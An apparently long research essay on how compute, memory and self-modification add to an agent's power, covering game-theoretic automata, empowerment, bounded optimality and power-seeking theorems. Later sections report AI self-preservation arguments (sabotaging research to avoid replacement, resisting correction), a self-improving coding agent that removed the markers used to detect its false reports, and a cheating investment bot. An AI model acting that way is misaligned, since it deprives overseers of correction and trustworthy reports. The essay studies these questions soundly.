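An average over goals can hide the fact that an agent can't reliably achieve any of them. Logicians studying groups of agents use a stricter standard in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), where a group can ensure a result if it has a strategy that works whatever everyone else does. With perfect recall, the strategy may depend on the whole history, while without recall it may depend only on the present state. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) studies the cases in between, because many games can be won only by a strategy that uses memory.

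With eight doors, a robot needs three bits to guarantee reaching the wanted room. The third bit raises its average chance of success from 1/2 to 1. In the logic, the claim that the robot can guarantee the room stays false through the first two bits and becomes true with the third. The difference between the average and the guarantee matters if an opponent sets the sign. An opponent who knows the two-bit robot's rules, and that it never randomizes, can always choose a number for which it fails, so its chance of success is 0.

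The logic leaves out how many goals the agent might have and how close it comes when it fails. A modeller could account for the range of goals by calculating the share that the agent can guarantee. The version of ATL that Berthon and colleagues study partly captures how close the agent comes, since it can express that an agent can ensure a result with at least a given probability. For example, if the number on the sign is random, the two-bit robot can reach the wanted room with probability 1/2.

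A strategy can also be too complicated to use. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (2017), give the example of a ticket machine. Some sequence of button presses may buy the right ticket, but most people can't follow it if it is too complex. They therefore ask whether an agent can guarantee a result with a strategy of size *k* or less.

Their strategies are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. For the ticket machine, the list might be:

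1. If you have no ticket and have not selected one, select.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

The strategy's size is the number of symbols in its conditions when they are written as logical formulas, which is ten here. The first rule already covers the other case, so the second rule can drop "have selected one", which reduces the size to eight. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that game designers could define a game's level as the size of the smallest winning strategy.

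For strategies with recall, the conditions describe patterns in the past, such as "the light was red at some point". A later paper, *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (2019), extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state, as in the corridor.

A limit on the size of a strategy only loosely limits the memory needed to carry it out. Berthon and colleagues note that a finite-state machine that carries out a list of rules may be exponentially larger than the list. A short rule can refer to a complicated pattern, which the agent has to track as it acts. The limit also doesn't account for the work of finding a strategy. The keypad whose code is four distant digits of π counts as easy to open by this standard, because the winning strategy is four keystrokes long, however much computation it takes to find the digits.

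### Remembering a limited set of plans

Empowerment counts the distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, so its usual form assumes that the agent can use every possible sequence of actions. *Impoverished Empowerment*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, limits how many sequences the agent can use. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid with walls. It can examine every short sequence but keep only a few in long-term memory.

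In one setting, the agent had 64 three-step sequences that led to only 16 end points. It could keep 16 of them, one for each end point, and still have the full 4 bits of empowerment. When Anthony and colleagues let it keep only 12, it dropped sequences to end points it could reach by many routes. When it could keep only four of the 4,096 six-step sequences, it kept ones leading to end points that no other sequence reached.

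When every move has a certain outcome, an agent that keeps *K* sequences of moves has at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits of empowerment, however many places it can reach. An agent that keeps four would have 2 bits both in a courtyard with 16 reachable places and in a small room with four. This limit corrects empowerment's tendency to value options that an agent can't remember how to use. But hard-to-reach places aren't necessarily useful, and an agent that keeps only the sequences leading to them may forget the way to the place it wants.

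The memory limit also reduced the search. The agent built 15-step sequences by extending its 16 best plans five steps at a time, so it examined 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion. However, Anthony and colleagues stopped using the result to rank states and used it only to pick out useful patterns of action. Their paper therefore shows how to add a memory limit to empowerment, but does not test whether the limited version ranks states sensibly.

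### How much memory it takes to beat a rival

Memory can also give an agent power over somebody else. In the game of odds and evens, two players each show 0 or 1. One wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random wins half the rounds against anyone. Over many rounds, a player with a better memory might hope to find a pattern in the rival's choices.

Game theorists model players with limited memory as finite automata, which are controllers with a finite number of states that take the opponent's last move as input. Each player chooses an automaton, possibly at random, and the automata then play each other forever. The number of states in a player's automaton measures that player's memory.

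A larger memory gives a surprisingly small advantage. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) that as both players' automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if one player's memory is polynomially larger than the other's. In odds and evens, a player with *n*² or *n*¹⁰ states therefore gains almost nothing over a player with *n* states when *n* is large enough.

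Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a short version of the proof. The weaker player defends itself simply by picking a random sequence of *n* moves and repeating it forever. Starting from any one of its states, the rival's automaton amounts to a fixed way of guessing the next *n* moves. The chance that it guesses noticeably more than half of them correctly shrinks exponentially with *n*. The rival therefore needs exponentially many states to have a good chance of including one that does well.

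*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that an automaton with about 2<sup>n</sup> states, times a polynomial factor, can beat every *n*-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds, and that no automaton with substantially fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> states can do so. In Ben-Porath's method, the larger automaton plays the best response to one possible opponent until it loses a round, then rules out that opponent and moves on to the next. Makarov needs fewer states than Ben-Porath because much of an opponent's design never matters while the larger automaton keeps winning.

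If we ignore the polynomial factor, beating every 10-state automaton takes about a thousand states, and beating every 20-state automaton takes about a million. Measured in bits, the defender's memory grows by one bit while the attacker's grows from 10 bits to 20. The defender therefore needs far less memory than the attacker in this game, whereas in Hex twice the compute was enough to win about two thirds of the games.

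The defence depends on secrecy, though. An attacker that knows the opponent's whole design except its starting state needs at most *n*² states, or 400 for a 20-state opponent, so stealing the design can replace nearly all of the extra memory the attacker would otherwise need.

### When a worse memory helps

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If they play exactly 100 rounds, each should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. Each should then defect in round 99 too, because cooperating can't change what happens in round 100. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two players with unlimited memory always defect and average 1 per round.

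The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that limits on memory can change this. If the game is long enough and each automaton's number of states is between a small root and a large power of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) in which both players average close to 3.

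In the simplest case, an automaton has fewer states than there are rounds, so it can't count far enough to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Larger automata could count that far, but in the known equilibria players must keep track of long, complicated sequences of moves, which leaves too few states for counting. Neyman shows in the survey that the effect disappears once the number of states each player has is exponential in the number of rounds.

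*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that cooperation remains possible even when only one of the two players has a memory that is less than exponential in the length of the game. If that player's memory then grew past the exponential threshold, the cooperative equilibrium would vanish and the player's average payoff would fall from nearly 3 to 1. The theorems show only that limited players can cooperate. Equilibria with much lower payoffs also exist, and the theorems don't determine which one the players will choose.

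Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* shows that a player can benefit from being limited. When an unlimited player faces a finite automaton, the unlimited player has a strategy that is best whatever the automaton does. In some games, the automaton can exploit this predictability to "blackmail" the unlimited player. This fails in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. There, the unlimited player can hold the automaton to the payoff the automaton could have guaranteed by itself.

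Berker and colleagues give an example in which better memory leaves both players worse off. Alice can try out an investment bot, first in a free trial and then with her own money. If the bot cheats in the trial, she finds out and the game ends. If it cheats later, it keeps everything. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over does best to be honest both times, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice knows this and invests, and both profit. A bot with perfect recall would be honest in the trial and then take the money, so Alice doesn't invest and neither gains anything.

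In a one-player game, more memory can't hurt a player who plays optimally, because the player can ignore what it remembers. The forgetful bot benefits from its bad memory only because Alice knows about it and acts on that knowledge. If the bot could secretly upgrade its memory, it would benefit.

Stavrianos's multi-agent version of POWER holds everyone else's strategy fixed. Even with a memory budget added, it could never show a loss of power from better memory, because a player with more memory can still use all its old strategies. With Alice's trust held fixed, the bot with perfect recall appears more powerful, since it can now steal her money. The measure can capture the bot's loss only if Alice can respond to the upgrade before the bot's power is calculated.

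## Measuring the power that comes from self-improvement

A robot can become more capable by changing its own program, without a new processor or more memory. Such changes can let it make the same decisions in fewer steps, or better decisions in the same number of steps. Suppose the robot in the ten-door hall has time for four steps, and working out a room's reward takes two. It examines two rooms and enters the better one, for an average reward of 2/3. If one step is enough to tell whether a reward is above 1/2, the robot could check four rooms this way instead and enter one that passes. At least one room passes 15 times out of 16, so the average reward rises to about 0.72.

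A program can also improve by storing what it has learned, such as the code for a keypad. A change may alter the robot's goals too, so that it gets better at choosing rooms but chooses them for a different purpose. These changes are hard to separate in a neural network, because further training can affect its search, knowledge and goals at once.

### What a better program is worth

Suppose the robot rewrites its code so that examining a room takes one step instead of two. The same machine can now examine four rooms, and the robot's average rises from 2/3 to 4/5. The own-procedure measure records this gain, but the shared-program measure stays at 4/5 because it is calculated with the one-step program both before and after the rewrite.

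| | Own procedure | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Old program, four steps | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| New program, four steps | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Old program, eight steps | 4/5 | 8/9 |
| New program, eight steps | 8/9 | 8/9 |

The table assumes that no program can examine a room in less than one step. POWER is 10/11 in every row.

The gap between the two columns is how much the robot could still gain by rewriting its software on its current machine. Nobody knows the best program for a real computer, so the size of the gap is also unknown.

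### Software gains in units of hardware

In the table, rewriting the program is worth exactly as much as doubling the machine's speed. Russell and Subramanian built a standard for judging programs on this kind of comparison. They suspected that strict bounded optimality was too demanding to yield many general results. Computer scientists face the same problem when they compare sorting algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in the running time. Asymptotic bounded optimality does the same for agents. In its average-case version, a program ℓ meets the standard if some constant *k* satisfies:

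$$V(\ell,kM,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V(\ell',M,\mathbf{E})\quad\text{for every program }\ell'$$

Here *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster, and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face. The robot's old program passes with *k* = 2. Russell and Subramanian say such a program is "basically along the right lines" and just needs a faster machine.

The worst-case version is stricter, because one value of *k* has to work for all sufficiently complex environments. Suppose a program rereads the formula for every room whenever it examines one, so an examination takes as many steps as there are rooms. To keep up with the one-step program, it needs a machine ten times as fast in a hall with ten rooms and a thousand times as fast in a hall with a thousand, so no constant *k* is enough. Faster hardware can't fix some faults. For example, a program that always stops after two rooms scores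 2/3 on any machine.

Russell and Subramanian also used *k* to work out how much extra speed makes up for an agent not knowing its deadline. Their universal program runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. To match a program designed for a deadline of *t* seconds, it has to finish the run for the next power of two, which is less than 2*t*. The runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total, so a machine four times as fast is enough. In the simulated mail sorter, the universal program on such a machine sorted more letters, and more accurately, than programs designed for each rate of arrival.

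AI researchers make a similar comparison when they describe better algorithms as a gain in "effective compute". In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a two-year-old training method needs about eight times as much compute as a current one to reach the same performance.

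But a single factor may not describe the gain properly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the same period to particular inventions. Small experiments and a survey of other studies accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from LSTM networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute. If that trend continued without limit, no constant *k* would let an LSTM match a transformer at every level of compute.

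These estimates concern training, so they show how few resources a developer needs to produce a capable system but don't directly measure how much power the system gains. As with extra hardware, that gain depends on the system's goals and how much compute it already has.

### When the improved agent may have other goals

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the rewritten robot will pursue an unrelated goal. It will then enter the best room by its new standard, which by the old standard is a random room, worth 1/2 on average. Judged by its present goal, the robot can expect:

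$$(1-p)\cdot\tfrac45+p\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac45-\tfrac{3}{10}p$$

Leaving the program alone gives 2/3, so the rewrite pays only if *p* is below 4/9, or about 44%.

This calculation measures how well the improvement serves the robot's present goal. People who share the building with the robot may care instead about how well it can achieve whatever goal it has. A robot with a new goal still examines four rooms and averages 4/5 when scored by that goal, so the change does not make it less powerful.

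The highest risk worth taking depends on how capable the robot already is. The table shows this risk for a series of upgrades in a hall with plenty of rooms. Each upgrade doubles the number of rooms the robot can examine.

| Rooms examined | Highest acceptable *p*, uniform rewards | Highest acceptable *p*, exponential rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 44% | 54% |
| 4 to 8 | 23% | 37% |
| 8 to 16 | 12% | 28% |
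| 16 to 32 | 6% | 22% |
| 32 to 64 | 3% | 18% |

The limit falls because a more capable robot has more to lose and, with uniform rewards, less to gain. If each doubling carries a 5% risk of the robot losing its goal, a robot with uniform rewards should stop at 32 rooms. With exponential rewards it should continue to about a million rooms, even though it has only a 38% chance of keeping its goal through all nineteen doublings. So whether an agent should stop improving itself early depends heavily on how much better the best outcomes are than the good ones.

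The result also depends on what a successor with different goals would do. If it would achieve nothing by the original goal's standard, the limit for the first upgrade drops from 44% to 17%. If it would keep some of the original goal and average 0.6 by that standard, the limit rises to 67%. The forum discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* (slang for runaway self-improvement) includes a similar argument that a successor sharing only an agent's more important goals may have enough extra power to justify the risk.

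### Would AI systems want to improve themselves?

Omohundro expects agents to improve themselves because the benefits last. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the conclusion simply: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." In the hall, this is correct when *p* is zero, since the robot then gains from any improvement it can make without giving anything up. But Omohundro also expects agents to protect their goals, and the two drives conflict when an improvement puts those goals at risk.

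The law professor Peter Salib thinks the risk is large enough to reverse the conclusion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he takes the standard reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI and applies them to an AI considering whether to build one. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes a similar argument.

Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and aims to build a more capable successor. It could give the successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scored it during training. But if the formula credits each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal, and the original will probably lose.

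A paper-clip AI and its successor could share a single objective function, so that every clip counts for both. Salib argues that they could still end up with different goals, because AI systems often learn goals that merely correlated with a high score in training. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, the paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, while its successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value casting. The first AI can't just copy its real goal into its successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

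Whether an AI holds back from improving itself then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and ensuring that a successor shares its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. On this view, AI progress should level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", while the systems work out how to align their successors. If aligning a successor were easier than improving one, AI systems would improve themselves at once. Salib finds this less alarming than it sounds, because humans can already improve AI and so would probably have solved the easier problem of alignment too.

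Part of Salib's evidence for this order is that GPT-4 could explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. But a system that can explain a danger won't necessarily act on it. The prediction is also hard to check. Developers, not AI systems, have decided how fast to proceed, so rapid progress since 2024 doesn't refute it.

Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum mostly replied that many improvements are safe. One pointed out that people already improve themselves with medication and practice, and would gladly accept faster processors if they ran on silicon. An AI could add a calculator or a search engine without changing its core reasoning, or make copies of itself that delete themselves after finishing a task. Another reader suggested going in small steps and keeping backups. Salib answered that a successor with new goals would protect those goals,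 and so would not want to restore the old version. Salib accepted that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform an AI's abilities.

The replies seem right about faster code. If the robot can prove that its one-step program always returns the same answers as the old one, *p* is close to zero and the rewrite is worth making. Salib notes that a large enough gain in speed alone could change an agent's priorities, as it might for a human mind running thousands of times faster than the world around it. But Salib's argument is strongest when applied to retraining.

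Refusing to improve can be risky too. Salib argues that AI systems have a reason to sabotage human research because humans tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. This also gives AI systems a reason to improve themselves. If developers will replace an unimproved robot with an unrelated one with probability *q*, the value of refusing falls to 2/3 − *q*/6. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4/9 to 4/9 + 5*q*/9, which is 72% when *q* is one half and 100% when the robot is certain to be replaced.

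Even if most AI systems would rather not improve themselves, one exception might be enough. Salib suggests that the systems could agree not to self-improve, perhaps by showing each other their code, and that the first ones would find this easy because there would be so few of them. Agreement gets harder as the number of systems grows. If each of a hundred systems independently had a 95% chance of refusing to improve itself, the chance that all of them refused would be about 0.6%.

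### Trusting a successor that one can't predict

To estimate *p*, an agent has to judge a successor that may be smarter than it is. The slow robot can't tell which room its faster version will enter, because the answer depends on rooms it has no time to examine. If it could predict every choice the faster version would make, it would already be as capable. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

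The robot can still work out that the faster version would average 4/5. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Even without knowing its moves, its programmers had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win and would search effectively for a way to do so. Trust in a successor has to rest on general facts like these.

In *Vingean Reflection*, the subject of MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares say that the usual theory of expected utility has trouble representing such trust. They review work on agents that use formal proofs instead. Such an agent would approve a successor after proving that whatever the successor does will be acceptable, without working out what the successor will do. They doubt that real agents will rely entirely on proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

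Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, had already found a serious obstacle to this approach. Suppose the successor takes only actions it can prove safe, using the same logical system as its parent. The parent would like to conclude that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. But by Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The parent would therefore have to prove each action safe in advance, which trusting the successor was meant to avoid.

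#### Will an agent keep its goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, left proofs aside and asked what an agent would do if every action could also rewrite its policy or its utility function, the function that scores outcomes. The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. The agent that they call realistic gives an action *a* after history *h* the value:

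$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

Here *h*′ is the history after the action and the next observation, and π′ is the policy that the action installs. The agent correctly expects its future self to follow π′, but it judges the results by its current utility function, *u<sub>t</sub>*.

A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues imagine one that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. It does best by that standard if it rewrites the function to give every outcome maximum utility, after which it has no reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will continue whatever it does. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may wreck its own circuits by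 accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

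This supports Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals, but not the idea that they seek to improve themselves. The theorem starts with an optimal policy, which cannot be improved, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. A faster processor adds nothing to POWER for the same reason. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do, so in the hall *p* would be either 0 or 1.

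Protecting a goal is also useful only if the goal is a good one. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers specify the utility function wrongly. If the designers intend the agent to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

The guarantee doesn't hold for limited agents, which have room to improve but can also damage themselves through self-modification. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misjudge their environment or discount the future incorrectly. They show that self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign one that started out aligned.

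*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the question of successors using agents that reason in probabilities, because Löb's theorem does not obstruct such agents. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

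In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, because any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent without it. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every decision in one enormous calculation never has to trust a successor, and no real agent could carry out that calculation.

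In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can leave it at odds with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. To prove that this kind of agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps never occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present their theorems as preliminary sketches. None of these results covers an agent that has something to gain from a smarter successor and is unsure what that successor will want, as a theorem would have to do to settle the dispute between Omohundro and Salib.

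### AI systems that improve AI systems

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Working systems test their changes instead. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked agents from a growing archive, had them rewrite their own code and tested the results on programming problems. The best agent completed 50% of a set of real software repairs and scored 31% on a second benchmark, compared with 20% and 14% for the original agent.

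The language model never changed, so these gains came from better tools and procedures around it. Some later agents made several attempts at a repair and picked the best, which uses more compute, so not all of the gain came from using the same amount of compute better. One agent also satisfied the test without doing what the researchers wanted. When they asked for changes that would stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, it removed the markers that the researchers used to detect the false reports.

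Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) produced faster code by having Gemini models propose changes to programs and using automatic tests to select which to keep. One result was a 23% speedup of a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, *k* is about 1.23 for that calculation but only about 1.01 for training as a whole.

The agents that repaired damaged neural networks for Faro and colleagues were doing real AI research, but they were working on other systems, so the work would not have made the agents themselves more capable.

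In all of these cases, people chose what to improve and how to measure success. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that such processes are often rigid, and that they transfer poorly to other kinds of task and adapt poorly as agents become more capable. They think effective self-improvement will require agents that can assess and adapt their own ways of learning.

Whether an action counts as power-seeking also depends on who decides on the improvement. If developers install the one-step program overnight regardless of what the robot does, the robot's power rises from 2/3 to 4/5, but none of its actions caused the increase, so none was power-seeking. If the robot can choose whether to install the program, and the program won't affect its goals, installing it is the power-seeking action.

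The definition doesn't depend on motives, so the agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* took power-seeking actions when they improved their own code, even though the researchers had told them to. Their success shows that such systems can improve themselves, but not whether they would choose to.

An experiment on that question would give agents many different goals and offer them an upgrade that takes time away from the task, without telling them to accept it. Researchers could vary how much the upgrade helps and how likely it is to change the agent's goals. Omohundro's argument implies that agents will accept more often as the benefit grows, and Salib's implies that they will refuse more often as the risk to their goals rises. An agent that did both would be weighing the upgrade much as the robot does when it compares *p* with 4/9.

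## What follows for the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking

The informal lists of instrumental goals include compute and self-improvement alongside survival and resources. Later theorems support survival well and resources less well, but none of the main ones shows that an agent has a reason to seek compute or self-improvement in order to think better.

### What the theorems cover

The results of Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open, and survival is the clearest case. They conjecture, but did not prove, that agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them.

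Benson-Tilsen and Soares deal with resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and mention computing power as an example of what Omohundro expected agents to acquire. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* illustrates the idea with an agent much like Minsky's, which wants computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As Tarsney describes the model, the environment is divided into regions, and the agent decides how to distribute its resources among them. Its choice affects how each region develops and what resources the agent has at the next step. Compute could be one of these resources, like steel or fuel, but nothing in Tarsney's description makes an agent with more resources better at deciding where to use them.

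Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of perfect planning. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the agent at once, or the agent survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. If any setting of the agent's goals makes it choose the ghost, swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death.

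The argument only requires the agent to be "retargetable", meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. The agent doesn't have to maximize anything. An agent that picks an ending at random also survives more often than not. The argument fails for an agent that always walks into the ghost, because no setting changes what it does.

Even a crude learning algorithm can qualify. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider an algorithm that tries moves for a limited number of rounds, estimates the reward for each, and then always makes the move with the highest estimate. With few rounds, it may never try the best move. Even so, among all the ways of shuffling the rewards, at least four times as many lead it to choose one of the other four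 moves as lead it to climb down the ladder.

That count is of moves, and counting consequences instead can give the opposite result. If every first move except climbing down killed the player, most goals about later stages of the game would favour climbing down. A modeller therefore has to know whether a change of goal would redirect the player towards different moves or towards different consequences.

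Compute affects these results only indirectly. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the game's first room. No choice of rewards can get it to leave, so the theorem doesn't apply. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from outside it, depending on which is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect and so will show stronger power-seeking tendencies. They also conjecture that a planning method that approaches the optimal policy step by step would show these tendencies after a finite number of steps. In this theory, better thinking makes an agent more likely to seek options, but the agent still has no reason to improve its thinking.

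The theorem can also fail to apply to a limited agent. The robot that had to choose between two corridors did better in the one with three doors, where it had time to examine every room, than in the one with ten. It couldn't evaluate any room before entering a corridor, so it would choose the three doors whatever its goal, even if the rewards were shuffled. A perfect planner would turn down the larger set of options for only three goals in thirteen.

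### Goals that come from training

Designers don't shuffle rewards at random, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines what happens when training shapes the goal. It assumes that the agent acquires, at random, one of the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end.

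The agent then meets a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has placed no limits on the rewards there, so Krakovna and Kramar can shuffle them freely. If carrying on gives the agent access to *n* states that it can return to often enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on. With nine such states, the minimum is 90%. A state counts if the agent's discounted number of visits to it is more than one. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay for good counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

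Some of the assumptions favour this result. Rewards are never negative, so staying on never reduces the agent's total reward, and an agent that shuts down collects the reward for that state only once. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The agent may have learned the wrong goal, but it plans perfectly for the goal it has, so a faster processor wouldn't change what it does.

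### Why free compute helps almost every goal

A budget-indexed measure fills this gap, and in simple cases its result is stronger than the ones about options. Let the robot in the ten-door hall examine rooms in random order and enter the best one it has examined. This time its goal stays fixed, with no averaging over goals and no shuffling of rewards. Suppose the goal ranks *m* of the *n* rooms equal first. The chance that *k* examinations miss all of them is:

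$$\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This chance is above zero as long as *k* is no more than *n* − *m*. The robot may then still lack a best room, and one more examination may find one. Examining an extra room never makes the robot choose a worse one, so a free examination raises its expected reward. The gains stop once the robot is certain to find a best room, which is true from the start if the goal values every room equally.

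The table shows the average reward for four goals in which every room is worth either 1 or 0.

| Goal | 1 examination | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room is worth 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Five rooms are worth 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Nine rooms are worth 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten rooms are worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Options don't help so uniformly. In the four-room building, a robot that cares only about the closet loses everything by going right, even though going right suits most other goals. An extra option that takes nothing else away can't hurt a perfect planner, but it often doesn't help either. If the ten-door hall gained an eleventh room, the new room would be the best in only one of every eleven ways of assigning eleven distinct rewards to the rooms.

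Tarsney's strongest result has the same form. It is the basis for the claim that agents with almost any goals would choose more of an all-purpose resource such as compute. The result applies when a new situation widens the set of available lotteries in every direction. The agent can then improve on any lottery it had before by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

In the hall, the second examination widens the set in this way, but later ones don't. A robot with one examination has to enter whichever room it looks at, so its only lottery gives each room a 10% chance. With two examinations, it can shift the odds towards any room or group of rooms. It can also avoid any single room with certainty, so a robot that only wants to stay out of room three has no use for a third examination.

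In this comparison, the room behind each door is a matter of chance until the robot examines it. If the modeller instead counts every door the robot could walk through, the robot already has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Compute would then add nothing to the robot's power, as with the POWER measure.

### Limits on the result

The result assumes that using compute carries no penalty, that it does not change the agent's goal, and that the agent uses it well. Each assumption failed in an earlier example. The robot that faced a penalty for each examination stopped after nine, the rewritten robot risked acquiring a different goal, and the robot with faulty readings did worse with a faster processor.

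The goal also has to be hard to evaluate. A robot whose only goal is to enter room seven has nothing to work out, so it gains nothing from a faster processor. It should refuse any trade in which it loses the key to that room.

An agent that already does well has less reason to take risks for more compute. Suppose there are many rooms, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the robot can gain unlimited computing power at some risk of ending up with nothing. A robot that can already examine *k* rooms should accept only if the risk is below 1/(*k* + 1). The limit is 33% for two rooms, 10% for nine and 1% for 99. As with risky upgrades, the limit is much higher when the best outcomes are far better than the good ones. With exponential rewards, a robot that can examine 99 rooms would accept a risk of up to 64% for the chance to examine a million.

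The agent must also discover that compute would help, and discovering this may take compute. Say the robot has to give up one examination to find out whether a vending machine works. A working machine lets it start again with twice its original budget, and a broken one leaves it with one examination fewer. With evenly spread rewards, a robot with two examinations should check only if it thinks the machine has at least a 56% chance of working, while a robot with eight needs only a 21% chance. So the robot with the smaller budget, which would gain more from a working machine, must be more confident that the machine works before checking is worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the robot thinks of the machine.

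When an agent must give something up to get compute, there may be no general answer to whether the trade gives it more power. The problem doesn't arise if the agent gives up nothing. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. In one version of the example behind the proof, an agent faces ten outcomes and two offers. The first lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers the first offer, because it succeeds every time with that offer and 92% of the time with the second. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second, because it succeeds 25% of the time with that offer and 11% of the time with the first.

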